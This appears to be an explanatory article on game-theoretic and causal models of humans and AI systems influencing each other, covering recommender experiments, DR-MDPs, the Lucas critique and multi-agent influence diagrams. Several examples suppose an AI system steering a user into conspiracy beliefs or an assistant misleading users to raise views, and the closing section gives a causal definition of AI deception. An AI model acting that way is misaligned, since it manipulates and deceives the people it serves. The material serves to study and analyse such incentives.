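# Game-theoretic models of humans and AI systems adapting to each other

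## Preference influence and the game theory needed to study it

Game-theoretic models of humans and AI systems treat a person and an AI system as two players, each choosing what to do in light of what the other does. Researchers use them when the AI system can change what the person wants, and the person may notice this, resist it or try to steer the system in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. A simpler and more common approach treats only the AI system as a decision-maker and has the person merely react to it.

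Recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, songs or films a user sees next, show why the simpler approach may fall short. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their political opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance did not change. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the conservative activist accounts that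 the algorithm had led them to follow.

Users also try to influence the recommender. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and gave 750 participants different explanations of how it learned their tastes. Participants who were told that "likes" and "dislikes" mattered most used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that listening time mattered most. Expecting personalised recommendations at the end also changed behaviour on almost every measure, which is hard to explain unless participants were trying to improve those recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half described trying to influence recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

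Each experiment isolates one direction of the loop between person and machine. Most formal work on preference influence has started with how the machine influences the person.

### A decision process with a changeable person in it

The standard model of one agent making decisions over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$ (the ways the world can be), a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function $R$ that scores each step. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a horizon of $H$ steps. For a recommender, an action might be showing the next video, and the reward might be a click.

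An MDP has one reward function, fixed for good. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put a family of them in its place. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is a tuple $M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$, in which

- $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, as before;
- $\Theta$ is a set of possible values of a preference parameter $\theta$, which fixes how the person currently evaluates outcomes;
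- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state and the next $\theta$ together, so that the AI's action can change both;
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward for a step as a person with parameter $\theta$ would judge it.

Here $\theta$ covers whatever inside the person affects the evaluation, which may include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The definition also allows any $\theta$ to be used to evaluate any step, including steps at which the person has a different $\theta$. For example, a teetotaller can have a view about evenings on which he will want a drink.

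Someone then has to decide which $\theta$ does the judging. One natural answer is to let the person score each moment as he is at that moment, which gives the real-time reward objective:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Recommenders that learn by trial and error to get clicks come close to maximising this sum, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time of the click.

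### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong. At each step, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure puts him in the state $\theta_{influenced}$ at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to $\theta_{natural}$, where he began. Judged by $\theta_{natural}$, each exposure is worth −100 and each step of doing nothing is worth 10. Judged by $\theta_{influenced}$, exposure is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth −100.

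Over $H$ steps, a system that always exposes Bob collects −100 once and 100 at every later step, for a total of $100H - 200$. A system that leaves him alone collects $10H$. With two steps, leaving him alone earns more, 20 compared with 0. With three, exposure earns more, 100 compared with 30, and the gap widens by 90 with each further step. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This happens even though the objective includes no reward for changing him, because his changed preferences determine the reward from the second step on.

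The totals over three steps depend heavily on who scores them:

| AI's policy | Scored by $\theta_{natural}$ throughout | Scored by $\theta_{influenced}$ throughout | Real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always expose Bob | −300 | 300 | 100 |

No policy is best in both of the first two columns. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when, as here, no single policy is optimal according to every $\theta$ that the person could come to have. Moving $\theta$ into the state and writing a single reward function does not remove the ambiguity, because someone must still decide how that function weighs Bob's two points of view. The payoffs alone do not determine the right weighting. The same paper gives identical payoffs to Diana, who is on the couch and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her, but is glad of the nudges once she is up.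 Many readers who want Bob left alone will want Diana nudged. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that alignment is underdetermined until someone assumes which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

Determining whether the AI has influenced Bob requires a baseline, and is a separate question from whether it should have influenced him. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy $\pi_{noop}$, which always takes a "do nothing" action. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if the sequence of $\theta$s has a different probability distribution under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{noop}$. Without exposure, Bob would have stayed natural for all three steps, but with exposure he becomes influenced at the second step and stays that way. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This definition counts side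 effects as well as deliberate steering, which suits a setting where the harm to Bob is the same either way.

The baseline is the weak point. A recommender must recommend something, so "doing nothing" needs a stand-in. Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news in another of their examples, and they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. In the experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues used the chronological feed. Their results also suggest that Bob recovers too easily, since he does so as soon as the AI stops, while the users taken off the algorithm showed no such rebound.

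### What Bob cannot do

Bob has no actions in this model, so he cannot even close the app. He doesn't know that the AI exists and has no expectations about what it will do next. This is a passive human model, in which the person makes no choices and their preferences respond to the AI's actions by a fixed rule, the transition function.

Giving the person even one choice, such as whether to click, changes the dynamics. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, the current one and the recommended content. Without a click, the content is left out of the average and the opinion drifts back toward the original. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the user starts at 0, and the platform keeps recommending content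 at 1. A user who always clicks ends up at about 0.29. A "reactive" user instead cuts the probability of clicking, say by half, whenever the opinion is further from the original than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.15, every click leads to another cut, and the recommendations gradually lose influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the click probability goes to zero whenever the recommended content and the opinions of the user's neighbours in the social network are both far enough from the user's original opinion.

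The user misses some content by doing this. Their utility function weighs enjoyment against drift, so the reactive rule gives higher utility than a fixed clicking rate only for users who care enough about keeping their opinions. The platform's payoff depends only on clicks, and it is higher with passive users. But the user here follows a rule of thumb, and in the mathematical analysis the platform repeats one recommendation forever, even to someone who has stopped clicking. We need a game-theoretic model to work out what each side would do if it took the other's behaviour into account.

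### A game between a user and an assistant

A game consists of players, the policies available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of policies. In this example, the players are a user and an assistant that recommends things to read. The assistant can recommend what the user asked for (*plain*) or push material that shifts the user's taste towards whatever keeps people reading (*steer*). The user can click freely (*open*) or hold back (*guarded*). The table lists the user's payoff first. The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible for an assistant whose revenue depends on engagement.

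| | Assistant: plain | Assistant: steer |
|---|---|---|
| **User: open** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **User: guarded** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is a policy that gives them the highest possible payoff, given the other player's policy. The user's best response is *open* if the assistant plays *plain* (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and *guarded* if the assistant plays *steer* (1 rather than 0). The assistant's best response is *steer* whether the user is open or guarded. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is a guarded user and a steering assistant, which gives each a payoff of 1.

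A passive human model, which takes the user's open clicking as given, predicts that steering is worth 4 to the assistant and that the user's taste shifts. Once the user can respond, steering is worth 1, and the user's taste may hardly move. Someone who measured only $\theta$ would then find little influence and perhaps no problem. Yet the user gets 1, while an open user with a plain assistant would get 3. The user loses that 2 by staying on guard, and the assistant loses too. Both would do better if the assistant could commit to *plain* before the user chose, so the order of moves matters.

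The conflict arises because the user's and the assistant's payoffs differ. A game that allows this is called a general-sum game, while a common-payoff game always gives the players the same payoffs. If the assistant had the user's payoffs, so that both got 3, 0, 2 or 1 in the four cells, *plain* would be its best response to either kind of user, and the only equilibrium would be an open user with a plain assistant.

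John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and policies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. Outside finite games there is no such guarantee. Carroll and colleagues point out that the contest between Bob's natural and influenced selves diverges. Either self can always outbid the other, so no pair of reports is an equilibrium. This weakens one possible defence of real-time reward, that Bob would have put the first exposure at far worse than −100 if he truly hated the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, any report below −170 does make leaving him alone the better choice. But if natural Bob reports −180, influenced Bob need only claim a little over 105 per exposure to reverse that.

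### Private information and Bayes' rule

So far both players know the whole table. Usually one player knows something the other does not, which game theorists call private information. The standard example is what the user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a common-payoff game between a human and a robot in which the payoff depends on $\theta$, which only the human observes. The human therefore gains by acting in ways that reveal $\theta$, and the robot gains by learning from the human's actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) uses the same framework to compare humans who teach on purpose with humans who just act on their objective.

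The assistant may have private information as well. Suppose the user cannot tell whether the assistant has the engagement payoffs, and so steers, or shares the user's own payoffs, and so plays *plain*. Let $p$ be the probability of a shared-payoff assistant. Clicking freely is worth $3p$ to the user and holding back is worth $1 + p$, so the user should be open only if $p$ exceeds one half. Say the user begins at $p = 0.4$ and stays guarded. Then the assistant offers a sample article, and it fits the user's request. A shared-payoff assistant would offer a fitting sample 90 per cent of the time and an engagement-driven one 30 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation under it, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

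$$p' = \frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

One good article is enough to make the user open up. But the engagement-driven assistant could change its policy of offering fitting samples 30 per cent of the time. If it also offered them 90 per cent of the time, the sample would carry no information and $p$ would stay at 0.4. In a game, what a player should believe depends on the other player's policy, and the best policy depends on what the other player will believe.

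Users can exploit this as readily as machines can. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) analyses a film platform that applies Bayes' rule to three models of its user: one who clicks only on horror, one who clicks only on comedy, and one who clicks on both. The user likes much of the horror and a few of the comedies. A click on a comedy has probability zero under the horror-only model, so a single one rules that model out permanently, and a user who clicks honestly ends up with a feed that is half comedy, most of which they don't like. If the user instead skips every comedy, including the good ones, the platform settles on the horror-only model. The feed improves, the user clicks more, and both the user's and the platform's payoffs rise. But the platform's records now describe how this user behaves under this algorithm, which makes them a misleading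 guide to the effect of a new one.

That user's taste never changes, and the human in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also has a fixed $\theta$. The DR-MDP lets $\theta$ change but gives the person no actions to choose. Combining a changing $\theta$ with a human who chooses actions creates a new difficulty, because a best response is defined relative to a payoff, and the AI may be changing the human's payoff.

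## When the human can be modelled as part of the environment

An AI faces a one-player problem rather than a game when a person's actions depend only on what has happened to them so far, through a rule that stays the same whatever policy the AI follows. This is true even though the person makes choices, and even if the rule is a complicated way of learning from experience. The person's memory becomes part of the state of the world.

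### Adding the human's memory to the state

Let $m_t$ be the person's memory at step $t$. It contains the preference parameter $\theta_t$ and anything else that carries over from earlier steps, such as habits and expectations. A behaviour rule $h$ gives the probability of each human action $a^H$, and a learning rule $u$ gives the probability of each new memory. Combined with the transition function $T$ for the outside world, they yield a transition function for pairs $(s, m)$:

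$$T'(s', m' \mid s, m, a) = \sum_{a^H} h(a^H \mid s, m)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a^H)\, u(m' \mid m, s, a, a^H, s').$$

An AI system can plan with $T'$ as it would in any other decision process. This reduction works only because the right-hand side contains the system's actions but not its policy $\pi$.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small model of boredom in which the viewer can be treated as part of the recommender's environment. The viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video just shown. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If every video has quality 1, attention span and watch time both approach 2. If every video has quality 0.5, attention span approaches 1 and watch time approaches 0.5. Doubling the quality therefore eventually quadruples watch time, and a recommender that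 includes attention span in its state can take this into account.

Often the AI cannot observe $m$. Its problem is then a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent acts on its beliefs about the hidden parts of the state. This can be very hard to solve, even though it is a one-player problem. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to help a player build a house in a Minecraft-like world without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$. They trained it with a fixed simulated player that imitated human play. With a standard learning algorithm, the assistant built essentially nothing, and the simulated player placed or broke 203 blocks, compared with 200 when playing alone. With their own algorithm, which predicts the player's actions and searches ahead, the assistant built about 27 per cent of the house, and the player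 placed or broke 158 blocks.

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models the human as a boundedly rational player who makes a best response, and shows that the AI's problem still reduces to a kind of POMDP. This is possible because someone who best-responds to a fixed guess about the AI is following a fixed rule. In the extreme case, $m$ is the complete history. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* allows environments to depend on the complete history, but needs a further condition to guarantee that an agent can learn to do well in them.

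### When people respond to the policy

The reduction fails if a change of policy changes people's behaviour before the AI has done anything differently. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who would like to watch a cat video but expects their recommendations to soon be full of them.

A thousand users differ in how much they would enjoy a cat video, with values spread evenly between −2 and 3. Their feed ignores clicks, so everyone with a positive value clicks, and the platform measures a click rate of 60 per cent. The engineers then announce a new recommender that learns from clicks. Clicking on a cat video now fills the next day's feed with them, which makes the user worse off by 1.5. On the first morning, the new recommender shows everyone the same cat video that the old one would have shown. The engineers'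 model predicts 600 clicks, but only the 300 users who value the video at more than 1.5 click.

The model's state is the same as it would have been under the old recommender, including each user's $\theta$ and the recommendations they have seen so far. Yet a user who values the video at 1 would have clicked under the old recommender but doesn't under the new one. No single behaviour rule $h$ describes this user under both, so no single transition function does either. An analyst who infers tastes from clicks would also draw the wrong conclusion about influence, because the 300 missing clicks look like a fall in the popularity of cat videos even though nobody's taste has changed.

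Adding the engineers' announcement to the state would work if users learned about the recommender only through messages that the model includes. But users may also hear about it from friends, or work out what it probably does from how the company makes money. To cover every such route, the state would have to include the policy itself, so choosing a policy would change the state before the AI took its first action.

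Bell and colleagues study decision processes of this kind, in which transitions and rewards depend directly on $\pi$ as well as on the action. They call them Newcomblike, after a philosophical puzzle about a being who predicts your choice. One of their examples can describe a self-driving car that is assertive on a share $p$ of its trips and careful on the rest. Other drivers know $p$ but not how the car will drive today. An assertive trip is worth $10p$ on average and a careful trip $5 + 10p$. Careful driving is therefore worth 5 more on any given trip, and an experiment that secretly varied the car's style from day to day would favour it. Yet the average over all trips is

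$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,$$

which is highest when the car is always assertive, because other drivers then stop cutting in. Bell and colleagues prove that learning algorithms which estimate the value of each action can settle only on policies whose every action looks best given that policy. Here, with enough exploration, that means always driving carefully, for an average of 5 where 10 was available.

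The other drivers in such a process need not be rational. A designer who knew how people would respond to every possible policy could still treat the problem as one player's choice among whole policies. Usually nobody knows this, because most of the policies have never been used. Game theory replaces the missing knowledge with an assumption about what people want and how well they pursue it.

### The Lucas critique

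Economists met this problem decades earlier. The best-known statement is by Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Forecasters at the time described the economy with equations of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, b, e_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ contains policy variables such as tax rates, $e$ is random noise and $b$ is a set of numbers describing how people behave. They estimated $b$ from past data and kept it fixed while they simulated new policies. Lucas objected that $b$ reflects people's own best decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If $\lambda$ stands for the government's policy rule, then $b$ is really a function $b(\lambda)$, and simulations that hold it fixed are not a valid way to compare policies.

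Lucas illustrated the size of the error with a tax credit for investment. Standard estimates treated any credit as permanent, but firms that expect it to end soon have a reason to invest earlier. Assuming a 14 per cent cost of capital and 15 per cent depreciation, he calculated that introducing a credit that firms know to be short-lived raises the amount of capital they want by about seven times as much as the standard method predicts. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, the increase is about 4.5 times the prediction. The firms receive the same credit today in every case, just as the users in the example see the same cat video.

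Lucas thought that forecasters could estimate $b(\lambda)$ if governments changed their rules openly and people understood the changes, but that responses to unannounced changes would remain unpredictable. This suggests that a company can more easily predict how users will react to a recommender if it has explained to them how the recommender works. But Lucas's remedy also requires something that doesn't change when policy does. In his model of supply, this is a parameter reflecting technology and tastes, which he expects to be reasonably stable. An AI that changes $\theta$ removes some of that stability.

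### Learning and anticipating

People can learn from the AI's past behaviour, anticipate its future behaviour, or do both. The cat video example shows the difference between the two. Suppose users have only heard about the new recommender, and what they heard may be wrong.

- Users who learn without anticipating ignore the reports. On the first day 600 of them click. If their feeds then fill up with cat videos, those who enjoyed the video by less than 1.5 stop clicking.
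- Users who anticipate without learning believe the reports and never revise that belief. Only 300 of them click, whatever happens to their feeds.
- Users who do both start out thinking that the reports have a 50 per cent chance of being true. The expected cost of a click is 0.75, so 450 of them click. (This ignores the possibility of clicking just to find out.) They then revise their belief according to what appears in their feeds.

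| Clicks per 1,000 users | First day | Second day, if clicks train the feed | Second day, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn, do not anticipate | 600 | 300 | 600 |
| Anticipate, do not learn | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Do both | 450 | 300 | 450 |

The 450 in the last column is a lasting effect of a false rumour. If clicks don't train the feed, the users who clicked find this out and keep clicking. The 150 who value the video at between 0 and 0.75 never clicked, so they have no evidence that clicking is safe.

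One transition function covers all the users who only learn. The engineers can't find it in the old recommender's logs, because nobody's feed had ever filled up with cat videos, but they can find it by collecting more data. Users who only anticipate follow a different rule for each policy that they believe to be in force. If users who do both would start with a belief of 50 per cent whatever the company did, their behaviour is a fixed function of their experience and the reduction still works. It fails if their starting belief depends on the real policy, for instance because journalists have investigated it. A one-player model can therefore include users who reason in sophisticated ways, as long as the beliefs they reason from depend only on experience that the model includes.

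### How existing models divide the work

Dean and colleagues survey formal models of how AI systems and users shape one another, with recommenders as their main case. They express each model as a coupled dynamical system. Each party has an internal state $x$, and two functions describe how the state changes and what the other party gets to see:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, u_t, w_t).$$

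Here $u$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $w$ is noise. The AI's output is the user's input, and the user's output is the AI's input. A model qualifies only if the AI's output changes the user's state, which excludes models where the user's taste is constant and the recommender only updates its estimate of it.

Dean and colleagues classify models by purpose, which may be to specify interactions for a simulator, monitor real ones, anticipate effects on society or control those effects. Most of the recommender literature concentrates on the last two. They also classify models by style, level of detail, mathematical complexity and how easily researchers can measure the variables. Finally, they group the recommender models by what changes. Models of viewers' preferences mostly use equations for how tastes change over time, or bandit models, in which showing an item changes how rewarding it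 will be later. Models of the people who create content mostly use game theory, because creators compete for recommendations. A third group, "other behaviours", includes viewers who choose their clicks to shape their feeds and viewers who leave the platform.

Research on changing tastes has therefore developed largely separately from research on strategic behaviour. A model in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) is a partial exception, because viewers' preferences respond to what they expect to see in future. But the model computes this expectation from the current recommendations by a fixed formula, so the viewer can still be modelled as part of the environment.

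The preference models and the creator models are both written as coupled systems in the same notation, but they also differ in whether $f$ changes with the recommender. In the preference models, $f$ is a viewer's update rule, which takes recommendations as input and stays the same when the recommender changes. In the creator models, $f$ is a best response to a payoff that depends on the recommender's function $g$, so changing the recommender changes $f$ for every creator.

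Research on both sides of this divide has continued since the survey. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a recommender that assumes users' preferences are constant while its recommendations change them. This is still a one-player model in the sense used here. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) uses a field experiment, in which a platform temporarily boosts certain videos, to study how users affect the recommender. Users' responses to the boost can shift the recommender's estimate of their tastes enough to alter their feeds after the boost ends. Someone looking only at later clicks could mistake this for a lasting change in the users.

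Performative reinforcement learning studies policy dependence, where deploying a policy $\pi$ turns the environment into a new decision process $M(\pi)$. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work looked for "stable" policies, which are optimal in the environment they produce, even though another policy might do better in its own resulting environment. That paper looks for the policy that does best when each is judged in the environment it produces. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also considers designers who draw a policy at random for each episode, and assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn. Users who know only that several versions are in use would respond to the mixture instead.

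### When the simpler model is good enough

People rarely think strategically about software, so a passive model or a fixed learning rule may often predict them well enough. Lucas accepted that his critique seldom matters for short-term forecasts, since people mostly adjust slowly and forecasters can keep re-estimating their models. Keynesian economists doubted that it explained the joint rise of unemployment and inflation in the 1970s. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike. The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against a fixed human model saved real players a significant number of actions, although those players wanted the same house as the assistant and so had no reason to be guarded.

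*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews a theorem on when mild responses do no harm. The theorem covers models that change the data they are predicting. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough relative to two constants of the loss function, repeatedly retraining the model on fresh data converges to a single stable model. With squared error, $\varepsilon$ must be below 1.

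Suppose that a recommender's estimate of its users' average taste is $\phi$, and that recommendations based on it shift the actual average to $0.4 + 0.2\phi$, so that $\varepsilon = 0.2$. An engineer who starts at $\phi = 0$ and keeps retraining gets 0.4, 0.48, 0.496 and so on towards 0.5, where the estimate is exactly right. Without the influence of the recommendations the average would be 0.4, so a fifth of the measured average is due to the recommendations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the data as they are, from steering, which means moving the data to where the model does better, and accurate predictions can result from either.

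The simpler model is thus reasonable for predicting behaviour under a policy close to the one that produced the data, especially when users don't know about the policy or have no reason to resist it. It is much less reliable for choosing between very different policies or deciding whether a change in clicks reflects a change in $\theta$. One way to test the model is to keep the AI's actions the same and vary what people believe about its policy. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues came close to this, and a model that ignored what participants had been told about the player would have mispredicted the behaviour of at least some of them.

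## Multi-agent influence diagrams

A multi-agent influence diagram is a drawing of a game in which arrows show what depends on what and who knows what. In such a drawing, the choice between treating a person as part of the AI's environment and treating them as a second player comes down to the type of one node. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced these diagrams in 2001, and published a journal version in 2003, as a compact way to represent and solve games. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, restate the definition and build on it. A diagram has:

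- chance nodes, whose values the world settles;
- decision nodes, each owned by a player who chooses its value;
- utility nodes, each owned by a player, whose values add up to that player's payoff.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node depends on the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the player sees the value of the node at the tail before choosing. If there is no such link, the player must choose without knowing that value. The arrows cannot form a loop.

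The modeller supplies a probability distribution for each chance and utility node, given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The players supply the rest by choosing policies. If $\pi_D$ is the policy at decision $D$ and $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for the values of a node's parents, the probability of a complete outcome is

$$P^{\pi}(\text{outcome}) = \prod_{V \text{ not a decision}} P(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V) \prod_{D \text{ a decision}} \pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D).$$

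Modelling a human passively moves the human's factor from the second product to the first.

### One human, drawn two ways

Suppose a streaming assistant knows whether a new film suits the user, and either recommends the film or advises against it. The user sees the advice but not the fact, and then watches or skips. (The numbers here are invented.)

| Node | Type | Owner | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
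| $X$: whether the film suits the user | chance | none | none |
| $D^A$: recommend or advise against | decision | assistant | $X$ |
| $D^H$: watch or skip | decision | user | $D^A$ |
| $U^A$ | utility | assistant | $D^H$ |
| $U^H$ | utility | user | $X$, $D^H$ |

The assistant gets a payoff of 1 whenever the user watches a film. The user gets 1 for watching a film that suits them, −1 for watching one that doesn't, and 0 for skipping. Thirty per cent of films suit the user.

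An engineer with logs from an earlier, honest assistant might draw $D^H$ as a chance node. Suppose users in the logs watched 90 per cent of the films it recommended and 10 per cent of the others. An honest assistant would then get an expected $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$ views per film, while one that recommends everything would get 0.9. Misleading the user therefore gains the assistant 0.56 views per film. In this model, the user keeps watching despite losing an average of 0.36 per film.

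Now let $D^H$ be a decision node. If some piece of advice made the user more likely to watch, the assistant would give that advice about every film. The advice would then carry no information, and watching would leave the user 0.4 worse off on average. So in every Nash equilibrium the user skips everything, the assistant gets 0, and misleading advice gets it no more than honest advice would.

A strategic user doesn't always remove the incentive, though. If 60 per cent of films suit the user, they still gain 0.2 on average by watching, even if the assistant makes the same recommendation every time. In one equilibrium, the user watches whatever the assistant recommends and would skip anything it advised against. The assistant gets 1 by recommending everything and would get only 0.6 by being honest.

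| Films that suit the user | Gain from misleading, user as chance node | Gain from misleading, user as decision node |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.56 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The two models rank the cases in opposite orders by how much the adviser gains from misleading the user. The adviser gains most from misleading a passive user when most films are bad, because there is more to hide, but gains from misleading a strategic user only when films are good enough on average for the user to keep listening. Someone who relied on the passive model to decide where to look for misleading advice would therefore check the wrong cases.

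### What the arrows reveal before anyone adds numbers

Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if changing the policy at the first can change which policy is best at the second. Their test for this uses only the graph. It adds a node to the first decision to represent its policy, then checks whether that node could still carry information about the second player's later payoffs once we know what the second player saw and chose. If the graph rules this out, the first decision is not relevant to the second under any probabilities and payoffs. Otherwise, it is relevant under at least some of them.

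In the film diagram, each player's decision is relevant to the other's, so the two must be solved together. The user needs to know the assistant's policy to judge what a recommendation implies about the film, and the assistant's payoff depends on the user's decision.

If we add an information link from $X$ to $D^H$, perhaps because the user reads a reliable independent review, the assistant's policy is no longer relevant to the user's decision, and the user simply watches the films that suit them. That decision is then a subgame, a part of the game that we can solve on its own. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, prove a general result of this kind, that no player has an incentive to signal a fact to someone who already observes it. A designer can therefore use the diagram alone to find places where an independent source of information would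 protect the user.

Subgames also help rule out empty threats, which a player would not want to carry out when the time came. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the policies remain best responses to each other within every subgame. Hammond and colleagues show that a diagram can have more subgames than the usual game tree for the same game, so it can rule out more threats.

### Interventions, announced and unannounced

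The arrows in an influence diagram need not represent causes. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a diagram whose arrows are causal whatever policies the players choose. A causal game can be used to work out what would happen if somebody forced a variable to take a certain value. The answer depends on whether the players find out about the change before they choose their policies. To represent this, they add a node for each player's policy, with arrows between policies that depend on each other. A post-policy intervention changes a decision while everyone else's policy stays the same, whereas a pre-policy intervention changes the policy node itself and lets the other players respond.

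In the version of the film game in which 30 per cent of films suit the user, the user goes on skipping everything if the company secretly makes the assistant honest, and both get 0. If the company tells the user first, the user watches what the assistant recommends and both get 0.3 on average. An unannounced trial would therefore suggest that honesty has no value. The secret experiment on the self-driving car in the previous section gave a misleading result about assertive driving for the same reason.

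A causal question about a game may have several answers, because the game may have several equilibria. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A hiring system sees only the worker's education. If both types are equally likely, the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. Secretly sending every worker to university could reduce this to as little as −1.5 or leave it as high as 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the players were in. If a publicly known lottery instead sends half of all workers, education no longer indicates a worker's type, so the system hires everyone and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

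An announced policy can also determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person and a robot each get a payoff of 1 if the robot cooks while the person pays someone to take out the trash, and 2 if they do the job together. Both arrangements are equilibria, but if the robot is committed to collaboration in advance, the person chooses to collaborate too.

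Complaints about influence are often counterfactual, such as "I would never have watched that if you hadn't recommended it." An analyst can evaluate such claims with the structural version of a causal game, in which all randomness sits in separate noise nodes and every other variable is a fixed function of its parents. The analyst uses what happened to update the probabilities of the noise, changes the variable in question, and recomputes the outcome. The answer can depend on details that no amount of behavioural data would settle. In the passive film model, if a user watched a recommended film, the chance that they would have watched it against the assistant's advice could be anything from zero to one in nine, depending on how the noise works. Hammond and colleagues assume that players randomise independently in each situation, which here gives one in ten.

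### A causal definition of deception

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and colleagues use structural causal games to define deception. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, a player $S$ deceives a player $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if three conditions hold:

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision. Roughly, if $T$ were going to make that decision anyway, $S$ would be willing to switch to some alternative policy, such as an honest one.
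2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false. To believe $\phi$ is to act as though one had observed that it was true, when one would have acted differently on observing that it was false.
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and a target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for escaping attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then gets 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating honestly. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so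 it defends to prevent the attack. The target treats the weak signaller as it would treat one it knew to be strong. The weak signaller does not believe it is strong, so all three conditions hold.

The second condition is easier to satisfy than the word "belief" suggests. The target can know that every signaller defends and that one in ten is weak, and still hold back because the odds favour it. Many people would call that a calculated risk rather than a false belief.

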